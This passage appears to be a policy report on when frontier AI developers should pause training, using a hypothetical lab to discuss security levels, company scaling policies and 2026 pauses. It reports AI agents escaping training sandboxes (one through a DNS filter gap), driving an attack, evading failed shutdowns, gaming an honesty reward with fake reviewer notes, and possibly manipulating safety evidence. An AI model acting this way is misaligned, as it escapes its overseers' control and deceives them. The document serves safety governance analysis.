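OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If Larkfield spends $10 million a month on the monitored inference, monitoring would add about $2 million a month. The delays may cost more than the computing. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security,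 reliability and privacy work during its spring effort. False alarms also interrupt legitimate research, especially long tasks.

Isolation also makes tests less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so a model without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. Larkfield can put copies of the documentation and tools in the sandbox, which recovers much of the realism. Some tests still need live internet access, and Larkfield should run them only if it can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its limits. Anthropic will work with its partners to decide whether they can do this for unreleased models.

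With the ordinary safeguards on, a hacking test would measure the safeguards instead of the model. When Anthropic tried its production hacking filters on records of three of its incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, when the model would hardly have started. This was probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. A company that never tests without these filters won't know what a thief could do with the weights, or what would happen if a customer got around the filters. Anthropic argues that such testing is safe only with proper containment, which is a good reason to keep the filters that block hacking separate from the monitor that blocks escapes. Larkfield can then turn off the filters and leave the monitor on. Afterward, it can run the model again with its production settings to see how it would behave for customers.

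Better-behaved models may eventually need less containment. OpenAI set traps in a simulated version of its hacking test, and GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went for them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But good behaviour in one test doesn't always carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5.1 made no unauthorised attempts to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the simulated hacking tests.

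## What company policies say about when training must stop

Larkfield's isolation and monitoring may not be ready when its next training run is due to start. Whether it has to wait depends largely on what it has promised. The leading developers have published policies on this question since 2023. Anthropic's first policy contained a plain commitment to pause, but its current one has no such general commitment.

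### The if-then rule

A training gate is usually an if-then rule. If a model reaches capability X, protection Y must be in place or training stops. Larkfield might require SL4 protection for the weights if its model can exploit zero-days in well-defended systems, and otherwise stop the run at the next checkpoint. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. The rule also commits the company before customers and investors are waiting for the model.

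Any part of the rule can fail. Larkfield may be unable to tell whether the model has the capability, or may find out months late. Its managers may redefine the protection as the deadline approaches. The rule may describe the protection in detail but never require training to stop. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, loosening the test for the capability, narrowing the protection and finally removing the general duty to stop.

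### Anthropic's commitment to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level.

To keep that promise, Anthropic had to know when a model was approaching the next level. It measured growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic tested its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The effective compute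 of a model that passed one round could grow only fourfold before the next, so the warning should have come before the model reached that level.

In practice, nobody could measure the factor of six. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable for the models of 2024.

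Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its policy kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it no longer required tests fixed in advance. Instead, Anthropic would make a written case every six months, rather than every three, that a model was far enough from each threshold. The policy also began to define security by the result required, with less detail about specific measures. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

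Those are good reasons, but the change made the gate harder to check. An outsider can find out whether a model passed a named test, but judging whether an argument is good enough takes expertise and access. The people at Anthropic who judged the argument also wanted to train the next model.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another commitment, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer covered insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons risk depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause that. Second, the risk from automated AI research came from sabotage by the AI itself,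 which doesn't require theft.

The reasoning about weapons doesn't cover a thief who posts the weights online. The amendment also exposed a weakness in the requirement, which is that Anthropic could, and still can, redefine the protection just before it has to provide it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the company could in principle change a threshold on the day a model crosses it.

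### Why Anthropic gave up the general rule

Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic argued that the old policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed the company to build its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also argued that three things had gone wrong.

Thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. For AI research, Anthropic decided two weeks before the rewrite that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for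 automating entry-level work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade officials and competitors to act, but it found that it couldn't make a strong case for action while it was uncertain itself.

The last problem was that one company might not be able to reach the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the if-then rule by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

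Anthropic split the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other recommends steps for the whole industry that Anthropic declines to take unilaterally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

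Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly, before it reached the levels whose safeguards it couldn't provide. But the vagueness of the thresholds doesn't justify removing the requirement to stop training. Anthropic could have kept handling uncertain cases as it did with Claude Opus 4 under the old policy, by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The burden of the next set of safeguards made this unattractive, so the decision depends on the argument about competitors.

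### Four thresholds in version 3.4

The version of Anthropic's policy that the company listed as current on December 2 dates from July 8, 2026. It has four capability thresholds. At two of them, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4.

The lowest tier covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of mass harm. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. It promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation.

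SL4 first appears at the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design such a weapon. Anthropic recommends protection that would stop even well-resourced groups from doing harm with stolen weights. Anthropic itself promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model, and advice to policymakers. ASL-3 corresponds to SL3 at best, so the promise is at least one RAND level below the recommendation.

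Another threshold covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Of the policy's thresholds, this one applies most directly to escape. The policy recommends that the developer show its systems won't commit such sabotage, by limiting what they can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring them and testing their inclinations. Anthropic sets no RAND level for this threshold. It promises to describe its models' abilities and its monitoring in regular risk reports. It expects to meet the recommendation but can't guarantee that it will.

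The highest threshold is automated research and development. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

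At this point the recommendations again call for about SL4, with defences chosen to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. The developer should also be able to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from misusing a model. Because AI systems may by then have written much of the safety evidence, reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

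Anthropic's plans for this threshold are less definite. They include ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Some of these are also goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The goals do produce results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic picks goals it considers achievable, while a rule that stops training until protections are in place has to hold even if those protections prove harder to build than expected.

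### A threshold met without a stop

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects.

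The case shows how hard it is to time an if-then rule. Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. In August its public risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's wider assessment that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI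 research right now*, 2026). A rule with a single cut-off can make a safety decision depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is too small to be a reasonable basis for one.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Version 3.4 of its policy does not require it to stop training. Anthropic recommends security near SL4 for this threshold, but the reviews reported in December placed its security at or just below SL3. Under an if-then rule that required SL4, Anthropic would have had to stop training. The old policy would probably have applied as well, since from 2025 it required safeguards at a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration.

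The determination could still have procedural effects. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and leaves so much out of the public risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must examine the full version. Whenever Anthropic defends a decision to go ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This makes that argument somewhat harder to use, but the approval still comes from within Anthropic's governance.

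### When competitors decide whether Anthropic waits

The remaining firm commitments to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.4. They concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that is three months ahead would therefore wait at most about three months, even if its security was not ready by then.

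Anthropic will also delay if strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then wait until it at least matches those competitors. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Larkfield adopts this appendix word for word and has two rivals, both about two months behind, one with excellent security and the other with poor security. Larkfield isn't far enough ahead for the commitment that depends on having a lead to apply. The commitment that depends on careful rivals doesn't apply either, because one of them is careless. Larkfield therefore doesn't have to delay training, although this situation is dangerous and, for a leading American company, likely. ABC News' *Anthropic delays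 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Larkfield would need strong evidence that both rivals were careful. That evidence is hard to get, because security is mostly invisible from outside and companies have good reasons not to publish the details. The commitment can therefore fail to apply even when both rivals are careful.

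Anthropic can do more than the appendix requires, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI both did pause some training that summer. Outsiders still can't hold a company to a pause it never promised, or predict what would trigger one.

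### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy has changed in a similar way but still has a rule for training. Under the 2023 test version of its framework, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. A "critical" score therefore meant development had to stop until better safeguards lowered the score.

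The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. A model with High capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. For Critical capability, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

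As written, this is a stronger training rule than Anthropic's because it requires safeguards by default, while Anthropic has to delay only in the situations listed in Appendix A. But it is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and that the security controls for High were mostly general principles, such as having a comprehensive threat model. Such principles are harder to implement and audit than a specific limit, such as allowing at most 20 people to copy the weights.

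The Critical rule first applied to a model in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at that level. Early evidence that Astra might reach it had already contributed to the tighter safeguards of August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the framework. So a threshold written in 2025 had some influence on training in 2026, even though nobody had specified in advance what it required.

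OpenAI has since described its safeguards for each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026): sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, also treats loss of control as a separate risk category.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties security to RAND's scale more directly than the other two. The September 2025 version recommends a security level for each capability threshold, from SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. For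 the thresholds on AI research, it extended this review to large-scale internal use. Both reviews cover the use of a model after training, so they are weaker than a rule about whether training may continue.

| Policy | During development | At release | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if protections for the next level aren't ready | Deployment measures must be ready | Measures set for each safety level |
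| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Delay only in the cases in Appendix A | ASL-3 safeguards, and a published analysis of much more capable models | ASL-3 or better for itself, about SL4 recommended to the industry at two thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards required at Critical | Safeguards required at High | Controls from High upwards, mostly stated as principles |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety case for large-scale internal use at the AI research thresholds | Safety case once a model reaches a threshold | SL2 to SL4 recommended, depending on the threshold |

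All three companies also let their protections depend partly on what other developers do. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A single developer with weak safeguards could therefore give all three companies a reason to weaken their own.

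### The argument against pausing alone

The argument for these clauses, which applies even to developers that aren't greedy, is that the danger comes from all developers together. If one stops to improve its security, the others carry on, so the most dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. The developer that stopped falls behind. It has less money, fewer good researchers and no leading model on which to study safety, and officials pay less attention to its advice. As Anthropic puts it, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In February and July 2026 it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

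In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does want the industry to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

The argument is strongest when the missing protection would take years to build, as SL5 would. A company that promised to stop training until it reached SL5 would effectively be promising to stop competing, and few people would believe it. The argument is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks or months. Amodei estimates that leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week delay he announced in November is therefore a real sacrifice, but it would leave most of such a lead intact.

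### What a lead is worth if someone can steal it

The competitor argument assumes that a careful developer keeps its lead by continuing to train, which is true only if nobody steals its weights. If Larkfield trains a better hacking model behind SL3 security, a state that can defeat SL3 gets that model without paying to train it. The most careless developer in the race may then be using Larkfield's model, and Larkfield's continued training would have sped up the rival it was trying to stay ahead of.

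This makes theft different from other risks that a company might excuse by pointing to its competitors. If a rival's model is going to help criminals anyway, Larkfield's similar model adds little risk, but the theft of a model better than anything the thief could build adds a great deal. Pausing has limited benefit, though. It keeps Larkfield from creating something more valuable to steal before its security is ready, but it doesn't protect the weights the company already has.

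The competitor argument is stronger for escape, because a careless developer's agents may break out whatever Larkfield does. But Larkfield would still be responsible for its own model's break-ins, even if somebody else's model might have attacked the same victims later.

### Promises that cost something

Critics also object that the new policies commit a company to stop training only when it would lose little by stopping. A company loses little by waiting if it has no close rival or if its rivals are all waiting too. The promise was supposed to matter when a close rival keeps training and stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Employees, officials and investors most need a commitment when the company has a strong reason to break it, since otherwise they could rely on its interests.

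Amodei's account of how a careful company influences the others supports this objection. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Those companies then become much more interested in it, he says. A recruit who chose Anthropic for its promise to pause could have sent them a strong message in 2023, but the message would be weaker if the promise depended on what those companies do.

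The incentives to keep training have also grown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, Anthropic's main business goal is the same capability that its safety policy treats as the most serious threshold. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. That prediction was too pessimistic, at least in the short run, because a month later Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

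The best answer to this objection is that a promise nobody could keep was never worth much. That is fair for SL5 but less convincing for SL4, which RAND designed to be reachable by a company with enough money and effort. Anthropic could have kept a binding rule for SL4 and made only SL5 conditional on what others do.

### Rivals nobody can see

A company that relies on the competitor argument has to judge how careful its rivals are, which it usually can't observe directly. It knows all the costs of its own security but hears mostly rumours about theirs, so each developer can sincerely believe it is the responsible one. Outsiders have no good way to check Anthropic's claim that no other leading developer has adequate protection either.

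A simple calculation shows what this uncertainty does. Suppose Larkfield and one rival each have to decide whether to pause until their security is ready. Larkfield values the outcome at 10 if both pause, at 2 if it pauses alone, and at 6 if it carries on, whatever the rival does. If it believes the rival will pause with probability p, then

value of pausing = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

Pausing is worth more than 6 only if p is above one half. If Larkfield puts p at 40%, pausing is worth 5.2, so it carries on. If the rival thinks the same way about Larkfield, it carries on too. Both end up with 6 when they could have had 10, and each can point to the other's decision as proof that it was right. This can happen even if neither is reckless. If someone they both trusted could confirm to each that the other was really pausing, p would rise towards 1 and both would pause.

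The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of carrying on while the rival pauses. If that were worth 12, because Larkfield could then take the rival's customers, Larkfield would do better by carrying on even if it knew the rival had stopped. Better information would not help in that case. The companies would need a penalty for breaking the pause, which they can't easily impose on each other.

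People who disagree about whether a company should pause alone often have different views about which of these two situations the companies are in. Anthropic's policy fits the hopeful one because it promises to match careful competitors once it has strong evidence about them. Amodei's November essay goes further and calls for a law. According to ABC News, he wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposal is the if-then rule of 2023, except that it would bind every developer at once and no company could amend it shortly before it applied.

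## Deciding whether to start, continue or pause a training run

Even under the law Amodei wants, a developer would have to judge whether its protections will be strong enough for a model it hasn't trained yet. Larkfield must make that judgment now, without such a law. It plans a four-month run to train the successor to its hacking model, and its weight protection has not yet reached SL4. Before the run starts, Larkfield's managers should write down how capable the model may become, which protections it would then need, when they will test it, what result would stop the run, and who can stop it.

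### Why release is too late

Theft is a danger from the first capable checkpoint, which may exist months before the run ends. A model can misbehave as soon as it has tools, which it usually gets during reinforcement learning, the training stage where it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A check at release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from building their first message board during training runs in May, or another OpenAI agent from getting onto the internet from a training run in September.

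It is easiest to decide against a training run before it starts, when there are no weights to steal and no chips sitting idle. Larkfield still needs checks during the run because its forecast may be wrong.

### Forecasting what the run will produce

Larkfield can plot its earlier models' scores on hacking tests against the effective compute used to train them, and extend the line to the planned run. It can also try a new training method at small scale first. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Small runs are poor evidence about abilities that appear only in large ones, so the forecast should be a range. Larkfield might put the chance that the model crosses its threshold at 20% by the middle of the run and 60% by the end.

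Tests can also stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far the ability goes, and OpenAI was concerned that some of the test material had leaked into the model's training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws and had experts assess Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system.

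On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It then applied its strictest controls to Astra before concluding on September 1 that the model had reached the threshold. Larkfield should likewise plan for a dangerous model whenever its testers can't rule one out.

### When the security upgrade has to begin

Larkfield needs nine months to reach SL4. If the model won't need that protection until the four-month run ends, the upgrade must begin five months before the run. For a run that starts on June 1, the upgrade must start on January 1, and both finish at the end of September.

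January 1 is the latest possible date, because it assumes that the model becomes dangerous on the last day. The general rule is

head start = length of the upgrade − time from the start of the run to the first dangerous checkpoint.

| First dangerous checkpoint | Upgrade must begin | Gap in protection if it began five months before the run |
|---|---|---|
| End of month 4 | 5 months before the run | None |
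| End of month 3 | 6 months before | 1 month |
| End of month 2 | 7 months before | 2 months |
| End of month 1 | 8 months before | 3 months |
| First day | 9 months before | 4 months |

The bottom row applies whenever a company gives more training to a model that is already dangerous, which is common in reinforcement learning.

Suppose Larkfield began the upgrade on January 1 and finds on August 1, halfway through the run, that the model has crossed the threshold. It can carry on and spend two months making weights that a state could steal, or it can stop until October 1 and finish at the end of November. Stopping keeps the model from becoming more useful to a thief, but a pause that begins at the threshold is a little late, because the August 1 checkpoint already exists and still has only the old protection.

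Starting the upgrade earlier insures against having to stop the run. If the run uses $50 million of computing a month, a two-month stop wastes up to $100 million, depending on what else the chips can do. With a 20% chance of crossing by halfway, the expected waste is up to $20 million. Starting the upgrade two months sooner probably costs less than that, even before counting the harm a theft could do, because it mostly brings forward spending Larkfield would have done anyway. These figures are invented, but a finance department can make the same comparison with real ones.

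Security projects also run late. If the upgrade takes twelve months instead of nine, even a model that crosses the threshold on the last day of the run will go three months without the protection it needs. Larkfield can move the run instead. If it doesn't begin the upgrade until April 1 and the work takes nine months, it can start the run on September 1 to avoid a gap for a model that crosses on the last day, or on November 1 to allow for a crossing halfway through.

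### Test points and a margin

Anthropic's first policy called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Within a single run, that spacing puts the tests too early. If a 120-day run uses compute at a steady rate and ends on a fourfold step, the earlier steps fall at about day 2, day 8 and day 30. After day 30, the company would not test again until the run was over.

Compute is an even worse guide to when to test during reinforcement learning, because behaviour can change within days. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. A checkpoint from three days earlier did neither. Larkfield should therefore run quick automatic tests every day or two during reinforcement learning, and full tests every couple of weeks.

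It also needs a margin, because the model keeps improving between tests and while the testers are working. The run should stop at a score below the threshold:

stopping score = threshold − fastest weekly growth × (weeks between tests + weeks to get a result) − allowance for weak testing.

Suppose the threshold is a model breaking into 50% of a set of well-defended practice systems. In Larkfield's earlier runs, the score never rose by more than 3 points a week. Larkfield runs full tests every two weeks, and each takes a week. Outside testers with better tools have sometimes got scores 10 points higher from a model. The stopping score is then 50 − 3 × (2 + 1) − 10 = 31%. Testing every four weeks would lower it to 25%. If Larkfield halted training while it waited for each result, it could raise the stopping score to 34%.

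A margin this wide will sometimes stop a run that would have stayed below the threshold. The managers will complain, and they can narrow the margin by running more frequent or better tests. They shouldn't narrow it just because the last model turned out fine.

The formula fails if an ability appears faster than ever before, so Larkfield also needs triggers that don't depend on a score. While taking OpenAI's new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. If Larkfield's model finds and uses such flaws in real software in the second month, the run should stop regardless of its average score.

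### Who can stop the run

Even when a company's monitoring works well, staff can still decide to continue despite the warning signs. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and advised that the test could go on. Anthropic had a less dramatic version of the same problem. Its monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

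Larkfield should name one person, with a deputy, who can stop the run without anyone else's agreement and whose pay doesn't depend on finishing it. A test that the team skips or finishes late should count as failed. A board committee should decide whether to restart the run, using conditions that Larkfield wrote before it began.

OpenAI is setting thresholds for reinforcement learning that separate behaviour needing immediate containment from behaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one. It is also working out who decides whether to pause work, isolate a system or approve its return. This grading is sensible as long as a model getting onto the internet without permission always calls for immediate containment.

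### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | The hacking test, then all work with the internal model family | Customer products | Case-by-case approval, with limits on network access, prompts and monitoring |
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer, longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
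| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and hacking tests on unreleased models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and manual review of some tasks |
| OpenAI, late September to October | Training, testing and other use with tools of its most capable models | Less capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the system by its own testers |

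OpenAI's July shutdown took several attempts. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the model family was shut down and its weights were locked up. But training and inference of the main model didn't end until July 25, and a stray checkpoint ran until July 29, ten days after the first alert. Larkfield shouldn't accept a report that everything is off until someone outside the team has checked.

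OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. Safety and alignment research got priority on the rebuilt systems because it might shorten the pause, so it was disrupted least.

Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic told Axios its summer pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31. Some high-risk tasks were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready.

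About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work as part of the effort that began in April, not as part of this response. Researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights. It probably did more to protect against theft than any of the summer's pauses, which were mainly about models misbehaving.

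OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, once its new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On September 20, an agent in a training run escaped again. The agent was doing a search task and should have seen only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

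According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. A shutdown system can't be relied on until it has been tested on a live run. Under OpenAI's August procedure, staff paged about a serious alert were expected to pause the run unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

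OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused the rest. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. By October 23, OpenAI had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

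Before resuming training, OpenAI used a large amount of computing to have its own agents attack the training environment. It had already cut most connections after July but had kept a few for metrics, logs and identity checks. The agents found flaws in nearly all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and messages between isolated tasks among the agents' findings. OpenAI patched the flaws, told its suppliers about them and tightened network security. It will keep frontier training off the internet until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

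OpenAI had better evidence for restarting training in October than in August. Before the August restart, it installed and tested new protections but left connections that its agents could exploit. Before the October restart, it attacked those connections at scale, found that they leaked, and repaired them. Larkfield should set a restart condition that it could fail, such as requiring that its strongest model attack the system for a week without finding a way out. Someone other than the system's builders should decide whether it passed.

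In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company postponing a run instead of interrupting one.

### Whether a rule required the pauses

OpenAI's slowdown over Astra came closest to following a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. But the framework was so vague about what Critical required that OpenAI's managers had to decide what to stop and for how long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were also rewriting the framework at the time. Outsiders will find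 it hard to rely on a rule that OpenAI changes the first time it applies.

The July shutdown and Anthropic's summer pause were both judgements made after the fact. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so none of its own rules required one. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. The letter may be part of the explanation, but public pressure is no more predictable than a manager's judgement.

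OpenAI paused a training run in September because its safety case no longer held. The safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and the first assumption proved false. Larkfield can build a good gate the same way, by listing the assumptions that make a run safe and agreeing in advance that permission to train ends when one of them fails.

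Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). His criticism is largely right, because staff relied on their judgement in May and June and let the work continue even though they saw the warning signs.

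Still, OpenAI's rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, wasn't involved. The internal model that drove the attack did not have that designation, so a rule based on capability alone would have let it run. Larkfield needs written triggers for events as well as capabilities. An unapproved connection, a message between agents that should be separate, or a missing log should each stop the run, even if the model's test scores are modest.

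### Locking away, restricting, rolling back or deleting

A pause is only one of the things a company can do with a model that has outgrown its protections.

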